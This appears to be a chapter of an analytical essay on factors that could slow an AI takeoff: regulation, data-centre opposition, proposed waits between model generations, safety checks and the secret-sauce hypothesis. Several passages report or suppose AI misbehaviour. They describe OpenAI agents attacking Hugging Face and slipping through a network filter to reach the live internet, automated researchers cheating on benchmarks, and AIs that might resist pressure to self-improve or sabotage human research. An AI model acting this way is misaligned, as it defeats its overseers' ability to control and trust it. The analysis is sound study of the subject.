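Regulation could slow AI, just as it delays the sale of drugs that have passed their trials but still need a regulator's approval. The reluctance of people who would have to work with AI could slow it too. Some of these obstacles would slow only the use of AI, as when a hospital won't let it read scans. A law that made a laboratory wait before a new model could work on its successor, however, would slow development directly.

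### How limits on use reach the laboratory

If governments banned AI from medicine, law and teaching, a laboratory could still run thousands of copies of a model on its own chips, use them to write code and plan experiments, and train a better model.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could also keep AI from replacing human researchers, even if it matches them at the same cost. For example, a rule that a person must approve every experiment would slow research inside the laboratory.

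Limits on the use of AI can slow research by reducing revenue. In the earlier example with two feedback loops, growth accelerated because the software loop (0.8) and the income loop (0.4) added up to more than 1. If bans and reluctant customers cut the income loop to 0.1, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow down. The laboratory would also learn less from its users. But turning income into working chips takes a year or two, so lost sales would have little effect on a takeoff that lasted only a few months.

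A laboratory that wants more chips needs data centers to house them, and local governments decide whether it can build them. This gives people who dislike AI some influence over its development, even if they never use it and no law addresses AI research.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that human and institutional limits matter more as AI gets more productive. One reason is cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a larger share of the economy. Suppose an economy divides its labour equally between software and schooling, and people always want the two in the same proportion. If AI makes software work ten times as productive, the economy can produce about 1.8 times as much of both, but schooling now takes 91 per cent of the labour. Another tenfold gain in software productivity raises output by only 9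 per cent.

Cowen thinks that inefficient sectors run or subsidised by governments already make up much of the American economy, and that they will adopt AI slowly or use it badly. He would try to convince people who work in AI of this by taking them to a university faculty senate meeting.

His other main reason is the O-Ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In some kinds of work, the worst performer determines the output of the whole team. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 90 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds 35 per cent of the time. If AI performs nine of the steps perfectly and a person still does the tenth, the success rate rises to 90 per cent, but improving the AI further cannot raise it. Cowen expects people to become the weakest performers in most work they share with AI, so that much of the extra intelligence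 of later models goes to waste.

Even in his drug-approval example, better AI would help somewhat. If AI found 500 promising drugs a year and the regulator could review only 50, companies could submit the best 50.

Davidson replies that abundant expert labour would find ways round such limits, such as a very reliable way to check drugs without human trials. He also imagines 100 million of the most competent people all working remotely on making and distributing COVID vaccines. They could have planned the best use of every factory and lorry in the United States, recruited and trained new workers, and instructed them as they worked.

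In 2020, Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it about eleven months later. That was far faster than usual, which shows that institutions can hurry when enough people want the result. But testing and production took up nearly all of the eleven months, so a cleverer designer could have saved only a few days.

Davidson and Cowen disagree less about AI research than about the wider economy. In Davidson's model, economic output depends much more on physical infrastructure than research does, and he expects delays in moving workers to new jobs to matter more outside AI research than within it. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which AI doesn't have to work with people. A laboratory that had automated all its research might fit that exception well.

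Cowen's forecast is also about economic growth. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year, partly because American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent through centuries of technological change. At 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the economy would double in 28 years instead of 35. Cowen says he is not pessimistic about what the models can do. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect a slow takeoff in impact, but a reason to expect a slow takeoff in capability only if people remain a necessary part of AI research.

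### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres in the United States has grown quickly. According to Fortune (2026), the number of cancelled projects rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and developers or local governments cancelled more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter. That total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

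Estimates of the value of cancelled data center projects vary widely. An earlier tally put it at $85 billion over three years. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts it at $260 billion or more for the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter. These two totals are not comparable, because Heatmap used a new method to value the projects. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports an estimate of $64 billion for the third quarter by the firm Relae. Relae counted 16 cancelled projects, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

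These figures probably overstate the effect on AI. Heatmap compares its $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year, but the cost of a large project is usually spread over several years. A developer that loses one site can also look for another. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found in October that the number of projects starting construction was still rising fast. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it. According to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, developers have also started to sue over local refusals and have won some early victories.

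As long as chip factories limit the supply of AI hardware, refusing a data center site mostly changes where the chips go. Opposition would reduce total computing capacity only if sites became scarcer than chips. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, from 100 units to 250. If opposition blocked a third of the new capacity, it would grow only twofold. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 2.5, which is a fairly mild slowdown.

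A large data centre takes about two years to build, so a project that a county stops in 2026 might otherwise have opened in 2028. If human-level AI arrived that year, the laboratory that developed it would start with fewer chips because of such decisions. Cancellations during a one-year takeoff would hardly affect the takeoff, because few of those projects would have opened before it ended.

Statewide bans could have a larger effect. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose one, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. According to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, the text of her announcement, the order pauses state environmental permits for very large data centres for up to a year while officials write new rules. Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a ban. Legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres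 in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered moratoriums. After the November elections, some leading Democrats in the US House of Representatives called for a national moratorium.

Even a national moratorium would leave laboratories with their existing chips. It could slow growth in computing power for years, but a software intelligence explosion could continue on those chips.

### Proposals to slow AI research itself

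The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, all from employees of leading AI companies. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter asked for the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026).

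In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies had to slow down. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risks. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products is generally suspect under competition law, whatever their reasons.

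*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. A laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed training its next model, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

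Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. This approach depends on measuring intelligence above the human level, which Genewein and colleagues listed among their seven bottlenecks because nobody has a quick and reliable test. A waiting period is easier to enforce, since it requires only tracking dates and a rule about which models count.

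GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes a September paper, also recommends limiting how fast AI's capabilities grow. The paper's authors include Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want governments to prepare early because there may be no time to act once an intelligence explosion has begun (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

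None of these limits on research was law in early December 2026. The binding measures all concerned data centres:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause on New York permits for very large data centres | Binding executive order, for up to a year |
| Local refusals and zoning bans | Binding unless a court overturns them |
| National moratorium on new data centres | Proposal from some House Democrats |
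| 14-day wait at Anthropic | Voluntary company policy |
| 60- to 90-day wait for leading laboratories | Proposal for legislation |
| Agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become | Proposal from OpenAI's leaders |
| Speed limit on growth in capabilities | Recommendation from researchers |

### What a 90-day wait would do

A required wait between AI generations slows progress more when the generation time, the time one AI takes to help build the next, is short. Suppose that each generation doubles capability, that a laboratory has to wait after every generation, and that no work happens during the wait. With a one-month generation time, a 90-day wait stretches each cycle from one month to four. The laboratory then completes three generations a year instead of twelve, and capability grows 8-fold instead of 4,096-fold. With a six-month generation time, the same wait stretches each cycle from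 six months to nine, and yearly growth falls from 4-fold to about 2.5-fold.

Ten doublings, with nine waits between them, would take:

| Wait between generations | One-month generation time | Six-month generation time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 60 months |
| 14 days | 14.2 months | 64.2 months |
| 60 days | 28 months | 78 months |
| 90 days | 37 months | 87 months |

If ten doublings were enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a 90-day wait would turn a fast takeoff into a slow one in the one-month case. In the six-month case, the takeoff would already be slow, and the wait would make it 45 per cent longer. A wait also sets a minimum length for every round, so the time between generations could not keep shrinking towards zero. Anthropic's 14 days would noticeably slow only a very fast loop.

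The slowdown would probably be smaller than the table shows. Amodei's proposal restricts what a new model may do, so people and older models could keep working in the meantime. If the previous model did research half as fast as the new one, it could finish a one-month generation in two months, before a 90-day wait ended. The loop would then run at a little under half its original speed instead of a quarter.

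The rule would also apply only to a "much stronger" model, a term that would need a definition. If it meant a tenfold gain in capability, a laboratory would go through about three doublings before each wait. Ten doublings with a one-month generation time would then take about 16 months instead of 37. A laboratory might also release many small improvements, each just below the threshold, so a workable law would have to add up all improvements since the last wait.

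### Regulatory capture

Critics suspect the companies asking for these rules of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve an industry's own interests, often by hindering new competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September to letting the industry police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race.

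Whether a rule favours the leader depends on how it is written. Testing requirements could protect the leaders, because a company with thousands of staff can afford outside audits more easily than a small rival can. A wait that applied only to the most capable models would help followers, who could keep going while the leader waited. A wait for every company's new models would slow them all and might keep the leader ahead. The charge that the plan protects the leaders is therefore more plausible for some parts than others. It is a good reason to have somebody other than the companies write the rules, but it doesn't show that a wait would fail to slow a takeoff.

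In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei's claim is wrong, a wait of 60 to 90 days might be far too short.

### Rivals who do not wait

Competition works against any voluntary slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories might both prefer that both wait, but one that continues while its rival waits can take the rival's customers. Each therefore has a reason to continue whatever the other does. A law that applied to both would remove that reason, at least within one country.

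The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 it wants in law is to be expected from a company in its position. Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could work well for outside evaluators, which cost little compared with a training run, but it seems much less likely to work for a wait that would set a company back several generations of AI.

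Countries face the same problem, but have no government above them. Suppose one country enforces a 90-day wait and a rival that starts six doublings behind does not. With a one-month generation time, the rival gains nine doublings a year on the leader and catches up in eight months. With a six-month generation time, it gains only two thirds of a doubling a year and needs nine years. A country that adopts a wait alone therefore loses its lead fastest when generation times are short, which is also when a wait would slow a takeoff most.

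A shortage of chips in the country that is behind could give the leading country more time. The example assumes that both countries' AIs improve equally fast when neither waits, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's total computing output to be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. This is one reason Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of an agreement on the speed of research.

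Such an agreement would also be hard to check. Researchers can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images of its cooling units, as Cottier and Bye did at Horinger, but the images can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running a new model before the agreement allows it. GovAI recommends developing ways to verify agreements before anyone needs them. Verifying a limit on software research would probably require inspectors in the laboratories or monitoring devices on the chips.

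## Alignment as a limit on self-improvement

It is hard to check whether a new AI does what its makers intend, and people have drawn two arguments for slower self-improvement from this. The first is that developers have to test each new system before they trust it, which takes time. The second is that an AI with goals of its own can't be sure a more capable successor would share them, so it might decline to build one. The developers' problem has already interrupted training at a leading laboratory, while the argument about the AI's own goals is still theoretical.

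### When the AI is better than its judges

A laboratory improves an AI by trying many changes and keeping those that score best, so it needs a score it can trust. Random errors in the score slow progress without stopping it. If a laboratory tries 100 changes and keeps the one that scores highest, that change will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average change when the score is exact, and still about 1.8 better when the errors vary as much as the changes' true quality.

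A flaw that the AI can exploit is worse, because a wider search is more likely to find it. Suppose that one change in 1,000 earns a perfect score through a bug. A laboratory that tries ten changes has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the bug. With 1,000 changes the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 the laboratory is almost certain to hit it. A test that worked well for a few hundred human researchers could fail quickly once 100,000 AI researchers started work. Genewein and colleagues add that automatic tests mostly cover behaviour their designers expected, so a strong search tends to find behaviour the tests don't cover.

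Evaluating an AI gets harder when it does work that no person could do, because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. Genewein and colleagues suggest letting AIs compete or set problems for one another, which gives a result even if no person can follow the work. But the researchers don't know how to turn the results into a measure of general ability. Developers could also judge an AI by its contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Such a contribution is harder to fake, but results come rarely, so each round of improvement takes longer.

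A judge can sometimes evaluate the work of a more capable system by dividing the task into parts. In Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, a weaker AI breaks a hard question into parts it can manage, and the combined answers help train a stronger AI. This could work for a long program whose functions can each be tested. It is less clear how to divide up the question of whether a research plan deserves two years of work.

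Alignment is especially difficult to test. Developers can time code to see whether it has become faster, but a test of honesty only measures how a model behaves during the test. A model that detects the test may behave differently elsewhere.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to research. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

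Another pause followed in September. OpenAI had given an AI agent in training a stored copy of the web to search, but on 20 September the agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's safety argument for the run had assumed this was impossible, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

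The full pause was shorter. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided on it hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, so it lasted about six days. Even if both pauses had stopped everything throughout, the delay would have been 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year. But OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

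OpenAI has also added permanent checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training without live internet access and a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, proposes requiring safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company would like these to become safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that making them as rigorous for AI is difficult. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations, including METR, have begun assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.

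Some of these checks depend on people. If OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. This is manageable when alarms are rare. But if a laboratory ran 100,000 copies of an AI and each caused one false alarm every ten years, staff would have to deal with a new one about every 53 minutes.

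### How much checking would slow a takeoff

Checking also uses chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the AI it monitors. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run about 17 per cent fewer AI researchers. Progress could still accelerate, as it could with delays caused by data problems, unless checking took a growing share of the chips.

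For example, suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 in Jones's equation, so r is 1.2, and that the first doubling would take one month without any checking. The effect of checking on ten doublings is then:

| Share of computing spent on checking | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% shorter | 7.5 months |
| 17% throughout | 7% shorter | 8.3 months |
| Rises from 0 to 69% | Same length | 10 months |
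| Rises from 0 to 90% | 7% longer | 14 months |

Even if checking eventually took nine tenths of the computing, the ten doublings would take only about twice as long. The computing used for checking is therefore unlikely to stretch a fast takeoff to several years. Checks that only people can do are a bigger obstacle, because adding chips does not shorten them.

Fixed delays also reduce a fast researcher's advantage over a slow one. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that test ideas one at a time. The smarter agent deliberately picked the best available idea 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary agent did so 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both picked at random. In a purely digital setting, the smarter agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When some steps needed slow authorisation,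 its advantage fell to 2.8 times. Similarly, if two agents need 86 days and 10 days for a project and each must also wait 32 days for approvals, they take 118 and 42 days in total.

The simulation probably understates what a superintelligence could do, because intelligence in the simulation affects only which idea the agent tests next. It also assumes that the agent can't avoid the authorisation step. In September, OpenAI's agent got round a restriction of just this kind.

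### Can AI do the checking?

If AI could do alignment research as quickly as other AI research, checking might keep pace with progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safety training. For each failure, five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model with each one for about half an hour, and saw the resulting scores.

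The AI researchers reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general ability. The improvements held up on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements did not hold up when the AI researchers worked with only one benchmark, so a good result depended on having several measures of the same failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave each person up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Five AI researchers working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips used for training, whereas eight hours of a person's time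 cost $1,200.

Even here, Chen and colleagues found cheating by the AI researchers in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. One trick was to resubmit an unchanged method, since random error in the test could give it a higher score.

In the main experiment, a strong AI corrected much weaker ones, but during a takeoff an AI would have to align a system more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues came closer to this in a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version approached the released model's scores on the ten failures. However, people had already chosen what to measure and built the benchmarks, so this method would not reveal a failure in the next model that nobody had thought to measure.

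Alignment research is harder to automate when no benchmark can show whether a fix works. Chen and colleagues give the example of getting a model to reveal what it knows. They cite an argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such problems, because people's judgement is flawed and they miss its errors.

An AI with better judgement than the experts would sometimes disagree with them, and a laboratory could not easily tell it from an AI that was wrong. For now, AI can greatly speed up the repair of known failures, but people still have to decide what else might be wrong and which research to trust. By Amdahl's law, if repairs take 20 days of a 30-day safety review and AI cuts that to one day, the review still takes 11 days.

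### Salib's argument

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the usual case for fearing advanced AI to the AI itself. His argument has five premises:

1. An AI can be highly capable and still have goals that conflict with its maker's.
2. With almost any goal, a capable AI has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, which makes it dangerous to a maker with different goals.
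3. Aligning a more capable AI is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. AI will be able to understand this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can align the result.
5. AIs with reason to avoid self-improvement could resist pressure to do it.

Salib concludes that progress will level off for a while at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that an AI act effectively to achieve its goals.

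Salib defends the third premise against the objection that an AI could train its successor with the same rewards it was trained with. Salib answers that an AI often learns a goal that merely correlated with the reward. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it learns the goal of bending metal into clips. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips is quicker and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips but fails by the first AI's goal, because it doesn't bend metal.

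Salib cites an experiment that produced this kind of mistake. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI cannot simply copy a learned goal like this into its successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters and nobody can reliably read it.

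To support the fourth premise, Salib points out that most people can understand why misaligned AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He also considers the possibility that AI learns to align successors before it can build them. It would then have no reason to delay building them, but alignment would also be easier than AI research, so people would probably solve it soon as well.

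### Small edits, indifferent AIs and rivals

One reply is that many improvements would not change an AI's goals. If an AI rewrites the code that runs it so that the same parameters produce the same answers twice as fast, its goals should stay the same. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be relatively safe, although he thinks a large enough change in speed might alter an AI's priorities. He also expects building the hardware to attract attention, but software can be made faster without new hardware. This reply is limited because a laboratory can speed up the same model only so far.

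Small changes to the parameters are riskier because the risk accumulates. If each change has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that 100 in a row all preserve them is only 37 per cent. The AI might try to undo any change that went wrong, but Salib argues in an online post that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals. An unchanged copy could decide whether to undo the change, but it would have to judge a system more capable than itself, which is the evaluation problem again.

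Another reply is that some AIs would not care whether they continued to exist. An AI that only tries to finish its current task has no lasting goals for a successor to threaten. If the task is to train a better model, it will train one. An AI that wants paper clips to exist, whoever makes them, might accept a replacement that would make more. Salib concedes this for cases where the successor is perfectly aligned, but he expects many AIs to have goals about what they themselves do, because that is what training rewards.

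Current models already help build their successors, as Anthropic's use of Claude shows. Salib could answer that his argument concerns future AIs that pursue their own goals, but developers choose which AIs do their research and could retrain or replace one that refused. I think this selection is the most serious problem for his prediction, because even if most possible AIs would refuse, laboratories would mostly use the ones that wouldn't.

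Rivalry could also push an AI to build a successor that might not share its goals. Suppose the AI estimates a 30 per cent chance that its successor would share them. If nobody else could build such a system, the AI would do better to wait. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will build one with conflicting goals, waiting leaves only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding that outcome, so the 30 per cent chance from building is better.

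Salib thinks AIs might avoid this race more easily than people do. They could show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and at first there might be only a few of them. They might also sabotage human researchers' data and programs to stop people from building something more capable. Sabotage would require them to coordinate and go unnoticed in the laboratories trying to monitor them.

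*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. That incentive is real, but the argument does not answer Salib's point that the improved AI might pursue a different goal, a risk the original AI would have to weigh against the gain in ability.

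### Who would stop

Unlike a shortage of chips, misalignment slows AI research only if a developer, a government or the AI itself decides to slow or stop it. A model with the wrong goals can still write faster code and design a better successor.

Misalignment does slow progress when it spoils the research, even if nobody cares about safety. If an AI cheats on its tests, the laboratory may adopt changes that don't improve the system and build the next version on them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that such errors can accumulate from one round to the next and make a system worse. This gives laboratories a commercial reason to fix the problem. But misalignment would not slow progress if the AI did excellent research while pursuing goals its developers never intended.

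OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept delays, but both followed incidents in which an AI got past its restrictions. A hidden flaw that caused no incident might not have led to a pause. A legally required wait would apply even without an incident. OpenAI supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there, as Condon reports.

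## The secret-sauce hypothesis and the sharp left turn

Most of the limits described so far depend on today's algorithms, which need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of text. If somebody found a much better algorithm, AI might become superintelligent on existing chips before a shortage of factories or power stations could slow it.

### Three claims in one

According to the secret-sauce hypothesis, one fairly simple algorithmic insight would account for most of general intelligence. To override the limits on resources, the hypothesis has to combine three claims:

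1. General intelligence has a fairly simple core.
2. Present AI lacks it.
3. Once somebody finds it, it will run on hardware that already exists.

The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* contrasts the view that intelligence is a single technology a team can specialise in, like a car, with the view that it is a collective name for many separate technologies, like a city. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about this question.

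If any of the three claims is false, the usual limits on progress still apply. If today's language models already have the core, no insight is missing, and progress still depends on chips and data. If intelligence consists of thousands of separate tricks, researchers have to discover and test each one. And if the core is simple but needs far more computing power than anyone has, researchers could understand it years before they have the hardware to run it.

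### Byrnes's argument from the brain

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued for all three claims. His main evidence is the brain, which shows that some algorithm can learn to do science, run companies and build rockets without a more intelligent helper. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how this algorithm works, but Byrnes argues that none is complete, because a simulation based on a complete theory could do what people do, and the existing simulations have no practical use.

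The starting design can't be very large, because the whole human genome holds about 750 megabytes, according to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, and only part of that concerns the brain. But 750 megabytes is easily enough for a complicated design. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that twenty separate innovations would easily fit, and each might be hard to find.

Other critics doubted that present AI lacks what the cortex has. One cited a neuroscientist's view that AI researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Another suggested that the cortex and the Transformer both mainly build a model of the world to make predictions, and that the important differences lie in other parts of the brain. If so, human-level AI might be a language model with some additions.

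The claim about hardware is the boldest. Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI could run at human speed on something like a single gaming graphics card. He also guesses that training it from scratch would take 1,000 times less computation than training GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would then need

2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds

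or about 23 days at full speed. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the training run would cost between $8,000 and $17,000.

One commenter objected that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. If an AI needed one byte for each, its parameters would take up 100,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each AI would need 1,250 chips just to hold its parameters. Copies of today's models can share one set of parameters, but AIs that each kept learning from their own experience could not easily do that. Byrnes's estimate therefore depends on a machine being able to match the brain with far fewer connections, which nobody has shown is possible.

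Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 30 person-years at most. By his reading, the AI 2027 scenario has millions of person-years of work between the same two points. He compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch instead of copying people. Most of the effort would go into getting such a system to do things language models can't, and reaching superhuman ability would take little more. He expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, the remaining problems would be easy, so ordinary human effort would be enough without AI improving itself.

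### Which limits would remain

If Byrnes is right, most shortages would stop mattering for the AI's own abilities, though several would still limit what it could do in the world:

| Limit | What would change |
|---|---|
| Chips | Ten would be enough to train a human-level AI, and existing data centres could run very many copies |
| Time for experiments | Each training run would still take days or weeks |
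| Data | The AI would need far less human text, but it would still have to wait for the results of slow events |
| Money and energy | A small company could afford enough of both |
| Materials, factories and robots | Shortages would still limit physical production, but not the AI's own improvement |
| Regulation | Limits on data centres would hardly matter, while drug approval would take as long as before |
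| Alignment | Developers would still need time to check each new AI, if they chose to do so |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of more than a million H100s. If each copy needed the capacity of one H100, Colossus 2 could run over a million copies of the first human-level AI as soon as somebody trained it. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such an AI, which would make a legally required wait between generations very hard to enforce.

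The conclusion about training does not depend much on his exact figure. Even if his estimate is 1,000 times too low, training would take as much computation as GPT-4's, which leading laboratories can easily supply. The number of copies is more sensitive to error. If each copy needed 1,000 chips instead of one, Colossus 2 could run only about 1,100 copies. The laboratory would have a human-level AI, but chips would again limit how much research it could do.

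### From skilled human to superhuman

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that even if a new kind of AI replaces language models, it will improve fairly gradually. He argues that the first useful version would be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, so developers would run it in a huge data centre long before anyone could run it on a gaming card. That first version could already automate much of AI research. Developers would probably also combine it with language models, which would make it useful sooner and spread the gains over a longer period.

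Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research.

To estimate how much further an AI would have to go after reaching the level of a skilled human, Greenblatt looked at the game of Go. He puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. DeepMind's self-taught Go programs gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in training computation. Greenblatt concludes that closing the gap would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects a slower gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the top of the human range. The exact arithmetic gives:

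| Gain per tenfold increase | Extra computation for the whole gap | Time, if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 1.4 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 4.6 years |

Whether the gap would slow a takeoff depends on how many chips the first human-level version uses. If it uses ten H100s, a 560-fold increase requires 5,600 chips, and a 38,000-fold increase requires about a third of Colossus 2. A large laboratory could make either increase immediately. But if the first version already fills the largest data centre, as it might if Greenblatt's argument is right, the increase has to come from new chips and better algorithms. Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about how efficient the new AI would be when it first became impressive.

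Another critic argued from evolution that progress would be gradual. Evolution can keep a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. An AI with only some of those parts should therefore work to some extent. But one part could still have provided most of the benefit, and engineers might find the parts in a different order. A commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. The copy might not run until the last piece was in place, even though inventors originally improved the engine in small steps.

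Byrnes replies that anyone who expects slow progress has to identify what would slow it. It would have to be a missing ingredient that is hard to add, and without which an AI could produce impressive results but not become superintelligent. Greenblatt suggests efficiency. This seems reasonable, since early versions of most technologies are inefficient, but inefficiency would slow a takeoff only if the AI needed more computing power than existing data centres could provide.

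### Large breakthroughs and small gains

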